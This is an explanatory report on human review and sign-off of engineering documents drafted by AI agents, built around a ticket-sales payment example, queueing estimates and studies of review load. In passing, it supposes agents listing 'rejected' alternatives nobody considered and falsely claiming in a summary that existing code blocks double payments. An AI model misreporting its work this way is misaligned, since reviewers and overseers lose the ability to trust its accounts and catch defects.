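# Human review and sign-off of engineering documents drafted by AI agents

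## What the documents are for and what a review of them decides

Software engineers put much of their work into writing, both before and while they build a system. They propose designs, state requirements, list possible attacks and submit code. Before the work goes further, colleagues review these artefacts, which means examining them for defects and judging whether they are fit for their purpose. AI agents, systems that use tools such as a code search or a text editor to carry out tasks with many steps, can now draft all of these artefacts quickly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe a resulting bottleneck for code, which AI can write faster than people can review.

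### Four documents for one payment function

Suppose a website sells theatre tickets that customers can pay for at the door, and its owners now want to accept cards online. An agent could draft every document the project needs, and a different decision depends on each one.

The design document comes first. Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google* describes it as a fairly informal document that engineers write before they start coding, and that emphasizes the trade-offs behind each choice. For the ticket service, the main choice is whether to handle card numbers on its own servers or send customers to a payment company's page. The document lists the goals, the non-goals (things the team could reasonably want but has decided to do without, such as payment in instalments) and the rejected alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them. What the team builds depends on this document. If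 the team finds out after launch that it should never have stored card numbers, it has to rebuild the checkout and the database behind it, and deal with the card data it already holds.

A specification states what the system must do, for instance that a customer who presses the pay button twice is charged once. Programmers build from it and testers check against it, so an error in it goes into both the code and the tests, and the tests don't catch it. If the specification has no rule for refunding one ticket out of four, the software passes every test and the box office discovers the gap. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes the textbook author Steve McConnell's observation that changing one sentence of a requirements specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code and dozens of test cases.

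A threat model describes what an attacker could do to the system, how, and what the team will do about it. One well-known threat to a payment page is skimming, in which a hostile script copies card details as the customer types them. BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Software Development Requirement Changes*, a consultancy's guide to the card industry's security standard, lists two defences: an inventory of every script with a written justification for each, and a mechanism that detects tampering with the page. The team uses the threat model to decide which defences to build and which risks to accept. If the model omits skimming, nobody builds these defences, and because payments still go through, the team may not notice the mistake until card details have been stolen.

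The pull request, a proposed code change, comes last. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or ask for another round. They are deciding whether the change goes into the shared code. A change that rounds the booking fee wrongly is a real defect, but it is easy to undo because the team can revert it and refund some customers.

### How much a late correction costs

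Engineers commonly justify early review by citing how many times more rework costs when it is done late. One of the best-known figures comes from Michael Fagan, who developed formal inspection at IBM. According to his 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, rework is 10 to 100 times cheaper in the early stages of the process than in the last half.

The hundredfold multiplier has not held up well. Menzies and colleagues traced most citations of it to one 1981 book and its related works, then tested the idea on 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers logged when each defect was introduced, when it was removed, and how long the fix took. For defects introduced in the requirements, the median time to fix was 13 minutes at requirements review and 24 minutes at system test, and the difference was not statistically significant. The slowest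 tenth of those defects took at least 42 minutes at requirements review and at least 126 at system test, a threefold rise.

These projects were small, though, typically about six people for two months. All of them used a method with reviews and inspections at every stage, which may have removed the worst errors before they could spread. The data also stop before delivery, so they don't include design errors that surface after customers have entered their card numbers.

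The payment design is worth reading early because its mistakes carry over into other work, and some of them, like the missing skimming defence, will not show up in any later test. These are better reasons than "a hundred times cheaper", which a reviewer should not rely on.

### Reading, approving and answering for the result

People use "review" and "sign-off" loosely for three separate acts: reading the document for defects, deciding that the work may proceed, and accepting responsibility for that decision, to the organisation and sometimes in law. People confuse these acts because one person may do all three in a single click.

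The payment-card standard separates review from approval. If a company reviews custom code manually, the rule reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* requires a reviewer who knows secure coding and did not write the code, followed by a separate review and approval by management before release. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, a paraphrase of the standard, "management" can be a person with formal accountability for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. Stanford University's card-payment policy requires management to approve the results of the code review, which suggests that the approver may work from the reviewer's findings. According to WithPCI's guidance on approving changes, approvers also need authority and the knowledge to understand a change's impact.

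Open-source projects make a similar distinction with tags on each change. In the Linux kernel's scheme, "Tested-by" means that the named person tested the change successfully in some environment. The stronger tag, "Reviewed-by", means that the person carried out a technical review of whether the change is appropriate and ready, and passed any concerns back to the submitter. The documentation for Gerrit, a code review tool, reproduces this scheme.

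Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval. It links the second act to the third but does not prove that the first took place. This problem predates AI agents. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that at IBM around 1971, a requirements specification counted as complete once people had signed it. They often signed because the deadline had arrived, and rarely with a clear understanding of the contents. Development went ahead on that basis.

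### From inspections to pull requests

Fagan's answer was a strict procedure for a team of about four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each member first studied the material alone. The team then met for no more than two hours at a time, because they tended to find fewer errors after that. One member, usually the programmer, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic, while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error and moved on without trying to solve it. The author fixed the errors afterwards, and the moderator checked that every one was resolved.

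Inspection worked, at least by Fagan's own account. On one insurance program of 4,439 statements, design and code inspections caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months into use. Most of the logic errors among them were things the designer had left out. This was a single program by two programmers, and the total excludes errors that nobody noticed. Inspection was also slow, with a team covering roughly 150 lines of systems code an hour.

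Most companies found this too slow. By 2013, when Bacchelli and Bird studied the practice at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, review had become informal, regular and tool-based. Programmers sent a change to a few colleagues, who commented on it on screen when they had time. Reviewers still handle pull requests in much the same way.

Formal inspection covered designs and specifications as well as code, but Fagan noted in 2002 that code got far more attention, even though inspecting requirements and designs could bring larger benefits. He suspected this was because code was easier to inspect. Design documents could also be reviewed less formally. At Google, according to Industrial Empathy, an author may circulate the document for comments or present it at a meeting of senior engineers.

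### What else a review is for

Most people say they review to find defects, but only a small share of review comments are about defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. When the two researchers sorted 570 review comments, only 14% concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Six comments dealt with high-level problems and five with security. Suggestions for tidier code were twice as common as reports of defects.

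Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that they also review code to find better solutions, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. In a survey of engineers who write research software, *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) found that 78% considered mentoring in code review important or very important. Agreement is a more important aim for design documents. Industrial Empathy lists their functions as including consensus within the organisation and a lasting record of why the team made its decisions.

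These purposes are hard to count separately. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) points out that a reviewer who explains a defect has also passed on knowledge. The purposes can also interfere with each other. Fagan concluded from his experiments that adding even one more objective to an inspection markedly reduced the number of defects inspectors found, and he wanted alternatives to be discussed earlier, in a separate walkthrough. For the ticket service, that would mean one meeting, with the junior engineers present, to debate where to store card numbers, and a later reading of the finished document for errors only.

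Agents also interfere with the social purposes of review. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers in summer 2026, and 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee described himself as just a go-between for the author's language model.

### Why the work falls to senior engineers

Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortage of serious defect reports to the difficulty of understanding the change under review. Reviewers said that the hardest part was understanding why the author had made the change, and that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. About 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults.

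Much of the information a reviewer needs is scattered or unwritten. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists the places where reviewers look for it, including issue trackers, requirements databases and team chats. Some of it exists only in people's memories. A senior engineer at the ticket service may remember things that an agent would not learn from reading the whole codebase, such as that the seat-reservation system once froze on the opening night of a popular show, or that the finance department closes its books at an hour when the payment design schedules refunds.

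Newman and colleagues collected real cases of this kind. Developers said AI was imprecise because it lacked knowledge of the codebase and the situation, including knowledge that teams share among themselves. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken mail viewing almost all of the time. The team realised this only after the change was in. Such changes can pass their tests, and it takes someone who knows the product to foresee the damage.

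Design review exists partly to apply senior engineers' experience while changes are still easy. Senior engineers cannot read every code change, as Industrial Empathy notes, but they can read the design that many code changes will follow. Relying on them also means that the most important documents all wait for the same few people.

### What agents changed

Until recently, a reviewer could infer before reading a design document closely that its author had probably thought about the problem, because eight careful pages with diagrams and a section on rejected alternatives took days to write. *The RFC Glut*, a practitioner's 2026 essay on tianpan.co, calls the old document "a receipt for the thinking". (An RFC, or request for comments, is a design document circulated for discussion.) An agent now produces the same eight pages in under an hour, including a list of "rejected" alternatives that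 nobody considered.

This argument is based on experience, and no measurement of design reviews supports it. The evidence from code mostly agrees with it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said they now meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change more often, while 26% said less often. Interviewees said they could no longer use an author's reputation to decide how closely to read, because they could not tell how much of the work the author had done. But respondents were evenly split on whether they more often lack the author's reasoning when they need it for a review. The survey covers one company, about 9% of those invited answered, and the answers are impressions. It supports the weaker claim that a polished artefact has become poor evidence of thought, but it does not show how often the thought is missing.

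An agent's draft may be sound, and an engineer who has weighed every option may still let an agent write the text. But the reviewer of the payment design cannot tell from how the document looks whether anyone compared the two ways of handling card numbers. The reviewer has to judge that from the document's substance or ask the author.

### Evidence about code and evidence about documents

Most large studies of review, both before and since the arrival of AI agents, have measured code review. Fagan's inspections and the projects that Menzies and colleagues examined also include designs and requirements, but people wrote those, using unusually disciplined methods. One likely reason for the focus on code is that code review tools store every change, comment and approval in one place, whereas at Google, for example, most design documents and their comment threads are in ordinary shared documents.

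Some findings about code review should also apply to documents. Reading takes time, few people have the necessary knowledge, and as the number of drafts grows, those people have less time for each. Reviewers give better feedback on code they already know, and this should hold for documents too, perhaps more strongly, because a design affects more of the system than a single code change does.

The parts of code review that depend on running the code do not carry over to documents. A computer can compile a pull request and run tests on it before any person looks, and author and reviewer both have to accept a failed test. A design document can't be compiled, and the tianpan.co essay says it can be checked only against a senior engineer's understanding of the system and the organisation, whereas automated checks validate part of a code change. That slightly overstates the difference, because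 a team can prototype the riskiest part of a design, and Industrial Empathy counts a working trial among the best arguments for a design. Still, a prototype of the checkout would only show whether payments go through, not that the specification omits partial refunds or that the threat model omits skimming.

The team at the ticket service could therefore use studies of code review to estimate how many hours of expert reading it needs, but not what share of defects the reading will catch. Tests back up a reviewer of code, so the share of defects caught there is weak evidence of the share the same reviewer would catch in a threat model.

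## Measuring whether review is the constraint

Before collecting any data, a team can estimate its review capacity, which is the number of artefacts that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. If agents submit more than that, either a queue builds up or people review less carefully. Most companies that have measured this have seen some of both.

### How many documents one person can read

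Suppose the senior engineer at the ticket service sets aside 8 hours a week for design documents of 5,000 words each, and reads 200 words a minute. She needs 25 minutes to read each document once, so she can read at most 19 a week, even if she checks no claims and writes no comments.

Eight hours is a generous allowance. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 6.4 hours a week spent on code review, self-reported by open-source developers, and 3.2 hours a week in a case study at Google. At the same reading speed, a reviewer could read 15 documents in 6.4 hours or 7 in 3.2 hours.

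Checking takes up much of the time. To review the payment design, the engineer might open the existing checkout code to see whether it blocks double payments, as the document claims. If her checks and comments take 23 minutes, each document takes 48 minutes and she can review only 10 a week. If she reads each document twice and spends an hour on checks, she can review four. The estimate depends much more on what the team counts as a proper review than on how fast anyone reads, so it is better to time a few reviews that the team considers good. The figure of 19 is still useful as a ceiling, because someone who approved 30 such documents in 8 hours did not read them all at that speed.

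### How a queue grows before capacity runs out

With a capacity of 10 documents a week, 9 or 10 arrivals a week might look manageable, but the delays get long well before arrivals reach capacity. The simplest model in queueing theory explains why. Let λ be the average number of documents that arrive in a week and μ the average number the reviewer can finish. The mean time a document spends in the system, including the review itself, is

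W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula can be derived in two steps. When a new document arrives, an average of L others are waiting or under review. Each of them needs 1/μ weeks on average, as does the new one, so W = (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, or L = λW. Substituting λW for L gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, and solving for W gives the formula.

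For a reviewer with a capacity of 10 documents a week, the results are as follows.

| Arrivals per week | Mean time in the system | Documents waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 16 | no stable value | 6 more every week |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 documents a week adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. At 16 a week the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. After a 13-week quarter, 78 documents are waiting, and the engineer would need almost eight weeks to clear them even if the agents stopped submitting new ones.

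The model assumes that documents arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the documents in order, nobody withdraws one, and none comes back. Real queues break all of these assumptions. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review starts would be half as long. Agents that submit ten drafts at once make the wait longer. Returned documents can matter most. If 8 new documents arrive each week and a third of them come back once for a full second reading, the engineer faces 10.7 reviews a week, which is more than she can do.

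Little's law holds for any order of service and any pattern of arrivals, provided the queue is neither growing nor shrinking over the period. A team with 40 documents open that finishes 8 a week can divide 40 by 8 and conclude that a document takes about five weeks on average, without timing any of them.

The model also assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace and with the same care however long the queue gets, which is the assumption most likely to fail. When arrivals exceed capacity, a team can accept fewer drafts, find more reviewing time or let each review become shallower. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes how the open-source project Pi does the first, by automatically closing pull requests that don't come from trusted contributors. A busy team is likely to drift into the third option because it needs no decision.

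### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through such a change. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The November 2026 version of the study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

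Developers at the company started using AI tools in different months, and the researchers used these staggered dates to separate the effect of the tools from other changes. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption. In their preferred statistical model, they also compared adopters with colleagues in the same calendar month, so that the effects of a holiday or a new AI model release on both groups would cancel out. This works only if adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' without the tools. Adopters' output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

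Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. It is less clear how much of the rise AI caused. The researchers' main estimate is that adoption and accumulated use together raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. Two statistical methods designed for staggered adoption gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

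The effect on reviewers is easier to see, although these figures are trends with no comparison group. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number of approvals without comment per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. A human approved about half without comment, both before and after. Over the same period, automated AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

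These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had required human comments on the same share of changes as before, and reviewers had kept to the same pace, its volume could have grown only about 1.7 times instead of 3.1. Review limited how much careful human reading the company could do, but it didn't limit output, because the company let changes through with less of that reading.

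A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, or an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious remarks. Still, it would be odd for people to have less to say about larger changes just as their workload doubled. It is also unclear whether the automated reviews lightened that workload. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty with review volume than those who didn't.

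A delay figure for all changes can hide a continuing review problem. At the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that figure then improved. But for those that received human comments, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because a smaller share of pull requests received human comments.

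The study covered one company, which was keen on AI and had no cap on its tool budget. The researchers regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry, and the review figures may be unusually large for the same reasons.

### What a flat revert rate can show

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and it did not rise when a developer adopted AI. If thinner review were letting more bad changes through, a rise in reverts would be the most obvious sign.

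He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, and the small difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

These results count against a sudden drop in quality. If thin review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, the team would have had to revert them. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is easier than patching it. A wrongly rounded booking fee might go unnoticed for months, and by then the team may prefer to write a fix. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the company, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests,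 and the records don't show whether they repaired old defects or new ones. The researchers add that reverts don't capture incidents or code that has become harder to maintain, and that the company's label for AI-written changes may be skewed towards safer ones. Even if the share of changes reverted stays flat, the number of reverts rises with the volume of changes.

The revert rate may have stayed flat because the harm from thinner review takes longer to appear than the study could observe, or because the comments that disappeared had never prevented many reverts. The second explanation is plausible, since few of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted were about defects. The revert rate alone can't show which is right.

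The measure is nearly useless for documents. Nobody reverts a threat model, and when a reviewer misses a threat such as skimming, nothing in the team's records links the miss to the approval.

### From lines of code to releases

At the company with the mandate, most of the extra code got merged, but merged code must still be released before customers can use it. In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked how much of the gain remains at release. They combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting and reviewing code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI undetected, and compared how the two developers' activity changed.

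In the May 2026 working paper, developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) increased their activity by these factors.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
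| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Summaries of the study give different numbers because the paper reports both cumulative effects and the separate effects of each generation. Quartz (2026) reported the effects of agents that work alongside the developer, which were 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The paper's abstract gives the cumulative effects shown in the table, 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

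Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. How much of a gain passes through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort in later stages.

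The model's formula shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that, at some stage, 1% more input from the stage before initially adds 0.5% to output. (The 0.5 is an illustrative value.) If the earlier stage multiplies its output by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Twice as much code then raises output by 21%. With unlimited code the gain is only 26%, because human effort has become the limit.

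The paper does not establish that the human effort in question is review, and it does not measure how long reviewers took or how many pull requests were waiting. The researchers say the pattern is consistent with human bottlenecks, whereas Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity*, calls such bottlenecks "the culprit". The researchers also obtained the elasticity by fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so the estimate is not separate evidence for the bottleneck explanation.

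The table doesn't isolate the effect of review either. The gain falls most steeply, from 17.3 to 3.9, between lines of code and files, before any colleague sees the change, and some of that fall may mean that agents write longer code for the same job. The gain shrinks from 2.5 to 1.3 after a pull request is opened, when colleagues review the change, but testing, packaging and launch decisions also happen at that stage. A team can also put more changes into each release, in which case a small rise in releases doesn't indicate a blockage.

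The data come from public projects, so they leave out most of the internal company software that formal reviews protect. The shrinkage also continued after release. The researchers checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A lack of customers may be the constraint for some products.

### Task records from 500 firms

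Company data might show more directly whether review absorbs the time that AI saves. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, have studied records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. According to Jellyfish's summary of the preliminary findings, which cover 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, coding got faster and code quality did not seem to suffer, but business results had not improved to match. This is consistent with a bottleneck somewhere after coding, but it doesn't show at which stage.

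A related analysis gives some evidence that review does not cancel out the gains. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton classified about 17 million entries from the firms' task-tracking systems. After a firm adopted AI tools, engineers completed more of their tasks within ten days, especially coding tasks that needed little knowledge of the company. If a task stays open until a colleague has approved the code, as it does in many teams, review delays did not use up all the time saved.

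The mix of work hardly changed either. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were the kind AI helps with most, and adoption raised that share by one percentage point. If review had taken up most of engineers' time, one might expect the share to fall. But many teams never create a separate task for reviewing a colleague's change, and although code review is one of the study's twelve categories, the analysis gives no separate result for it. The study also covers only interactive tools such as Copilot and Cursor. Agents working on their own produce finished pull requests and eight-page designs while the engineer does something else, and Chen and Stratton warn that such agents may have very different effects.

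### What Anthropic reports about its own work

AI laboratories have used coding agents more heavily than most companies, so review might become a constraint for them sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck" as the company produces more code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

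Anthropic connects the bottleneck to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. Suppose a change to the ticket service takes 8 hours to write and 2 hours to review. If an agent writes it in one hour, the total falls from 10 hours to 3, which is 3.3 times faster, although the writing is 8 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the total would still be 2 hours. The law leaves out waiting, which grows when faster writing sends more changes to the same reviewers.

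Two articles from the technology publisher O'Reilly describe the same thing at Anthropic. According to one, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code, writing tests and tidying up existing code rarely do. She singled out the systems that automatically build and test each change. The other article reports that output per Anthropic engineer is up roughly 200% in a year, measured in code, and that the bottleneck has moved to review.

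These accounts come from people who know the work, but they are anecdotes from one company that sells AI tools for both writing and reviewing code. None of them includes the length of the queue, the hours of review per engineer or the share of changes approved without comment. Fung's list is useful mainly because review is only one item on it. A team that hired more reviewers while its changes were waiting for the test system would gain nothing. Anthropic also says its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, a shortage outside engineering that more reviewing would not help either.

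### Figures from companies that sell the tools

The most dramatic figures on review come from vendors. Faros AI, which sells software that monitors engineering teams, published data in 2025 on more than 10,000 developers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that, in this data, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. Organisation-wide measures of delivery, such as release frequency, did not improve. According to the software vendor NetForemost, Faros AI's 2026 report showed that median review time rose by 441% under high adoption, and 31% more pull requests were merged with no human review.

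Faros and CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, both benefit when managers believe they have a hidden bottleneck. NetForemost quotes CircleCI's finding that average activity rose 59% in a year while the median team's throughput on the main branch, the shared version of the code that goes to customers, fell 7%. Slow review or failing tests could cause that. According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, GitClear, another analytics company, found that developers who use AI produced about four times as much code as others and delivered 12% more value, but conceded that some of the 12% arose because stronger developers were more likely to use AI.

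The measurements can be accurate despite the commercial interest, and their direction agrees with He and colleagues. But percentages for "review time" are easy to misread. They normally refer to elapsed time, and a change may spend most of that time waiting with nobody reading it. Near capacity, a small increase in load can greatly increase elapsed time. In the queue model above, going from 8 documents a week to 9 doubles it. So a 91% rise doesn't mean that reviewers are doing 91% more work. If teams merged nearly twice as many pull requests, somebody approved most of them, but elapsed time doesn't show how closely that person read them.

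### Measures that locate the constraint

To find out whether review is its constraint, a team should first record when each artefact changes hands. He et al. divided the life of a pull request into three phases: from the first saved change to the opening of the request, from there to the first human response, and from that response to merging or closing. They ignored bots when timing the first response because a bot that replies within seconds would hide the wait for a person. Most of the extra time that AI-written changes took at their company came in the last phase, after a person had started reviewing.

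That last phase mixes two kinds of delay, since the author may be revising or the reviewer may have moved on to something else. So the team should also record each time an artefact goes back to its author and each time it returns. Code review tools store most of these events. For design documents and threat models, somebody usually has to keep a simple log that includes each document's length and how many minutes the reviewer reports spending on reading and checking. Two or three weeks of notes are enough for a first estimate of capacity.

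Every week the team should count how many artefacts arrive, how many it finishes and how many are open at each stage. It should also measure the depth of review by tracking the share of artefacts that no person read, the share approved without comment and the share that received substantive comments. It should report delays separately for each of these groups, for the slowest tenth as well as the median. Without the measures of depth, a team whose reviewers have started to skim will seem to have gained capacity.

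Work tends to pile up just before the constraint, while the people after it have time to spare. The team can then test whether it has found the constraint by adding capacity there for a short trial, because adding capacity anywhere else would not increase finished output.

| Suspected constraint | Where work piles up | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | With authors, who are waiting for someone to decide what the system should do | Have the product owner answer questions within a day |
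| Review | With reviewers, while testers have time to spare | Give reviewers more hours, with the same standard of review |
| Testing | After approval, in front of slow or failing tests | Add test machines or repair unreliable tests |
| Release | After testing, while changes wait for a date or for permission | Release more often |

Requirements problems are the easiest to mistake for slow review. If the payment design is sent back three times because nobody has decided how to refund one ticket from an order of four, the log will show a month "in review". Another reviewer would only ask the same question. Teams can tell the two problems apart by counting the review rounds and reading the comments.

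In a trial for the ticket service, a second experienced engineer could spend 8 hours a week reviewing for a month. If review is the constraint, the review queue should shrink, the share of silent approvals should fall or hold steady, and more finished work should reach customers. If approvals rise from 10 to 14 a week but releases do not increase, the extra reviewing has only moved the queue to the testers.

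## Finding out what reviewers catch

A team that counts approvals learns how much work its reviewers let through. An approval is evidence that a document is sound only if the reviewer would probably have objected to an unsound one, and the approval doesn't show how likely that was.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that a share p of agents' drafts contain a serious error, that the reviewer catches a share d of those flawed drafts, and that she never rejects a sound one. She approves all the sound drafts, which make up 1 − p of the total, and the flawed ones she misses, which make up p(1 − d). Among the drafts she approves, the share that still contain a serious error is therefore

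p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If one draft in five has a serious error, this gives the following results.

| Flawed drafts the reviewer catches | Approved drafts that still contain a serious error |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

At the company that doubled its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and those approvals could belong in any row of the table.

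In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) puts human review of agents' code close to the top row. He argues that a language model can write hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code whose errors nobody can see without running all the tests or tracing the data exhaustively, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. He also cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that reviews at Microsoft rarely caught deep logic errors. But his paper contains no new measurements, and his claim that human review provides "no genuine assurance" is stronger than the experimental evidence supports.

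### Detection rates in inspection and code review

Fagan's older figures are roughly 150 lines an hour for a team of four, and 82% of the known errors caught on one program. Later researchers asked whether such an elaborate procedure was necessary. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) summarises two of their results: more formality made reviews take longer without finding more defects, and a lighter process found as many defects as review meetings did. This suggests that reviewers found the defects by reading carefully, and that the formal procedure added little. All of these results date from when people wrote the code.

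Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report a more recent rate in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They seeded 48 quality issues into six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, each with a Java and a Python version. Twenty-nine developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, reviewed the programs under three conditions. Those who worked without AI found a median of 50% of the seeded issues.

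The recordings of the 72 reviews total just over 50 hours, or about 40 minutes per review. The programs averaged 250 lines, so if each was reviewed equally often, the developers covered about 360 lines an hour, including time spent running the program and writing comments. Each developer reviewed alone, at more than twice the speed of Fagan's four-person teams.

The 82% and 50% rates can't be compared directly, so the difference doesn't show that faster reading lowered the rate. Fagan's percentage leaves out errors that nobody ever noticed, while Tufano and colleagues knew every issue they had planted. They also chose not to plant easy ones, such as bugs that crash the program. Most of the planted issues (78% in Java and 64% in Python) made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating code or making a comment contradict the code it described, so the 50% is not a detection rate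 for serious bugs.

The developers' years of experience had no measurable effect on what they found, but the program they reviewed did. The odds of finding an issue in a set of text-handling functions, one of the two longest programs, were about an eighth of those in the maze generator. The other long program showed no significant difference, so length may not be the reason.

### Two forms of automation bias

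Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to accept a machine's error. For example, an agent may wrongly write in its summary that the existing checkout code blocks double payments, and the reviewer may believe it without reading the code. She can also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If an AI reviewer lists four weaknesses in the payment design but leaves out skimming, she may make sure the author fixes those four and then approve the design.

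In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite a study of experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. They also describe anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's judgement if they see it before forming their own.

A reviewer can catch a false statement by verifying what the text says, but to notice a missing threat, she has to think about what the text should contain. A list of comments from an AI reviewer draws her attention away from that.

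### Reviewing with AI comments

The other two conditions in Tufano and colleagues' experiment show how such a list affects people. In one, the developers started from a review written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In the other, they started from a review that the researchers presented as AI-written and that listed every seeded issue and nothing else. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments and add their own. The table gives averages per review, except in the last two rows.

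| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues they added themselves (by subtraction) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Seeded issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines that the whole group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

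GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded issues on average, and the developers who used them ended up at 50%. They would have reached about 71% if they had kept GPT-4's issues and found half of the rest. In this controlled setting, the developers showed the bias towards what the machine flagged. Each commented on about as many lines as a developer without AI, but as a group they covered fewer different lines because they concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to.

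The experiment provides less evidence about accepting wrong output. The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments, but many of those were valid, if minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two independent developers gave the extra issues that GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the seeded issues. In one program, GPT-4 missed a seeded bug that made hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of 16.

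The AI reviews did not save time either. Even developers with the complete review took about as long as those without one, because they had to interpret each comment and check it in the code. They were also no more confident in their own reviews.

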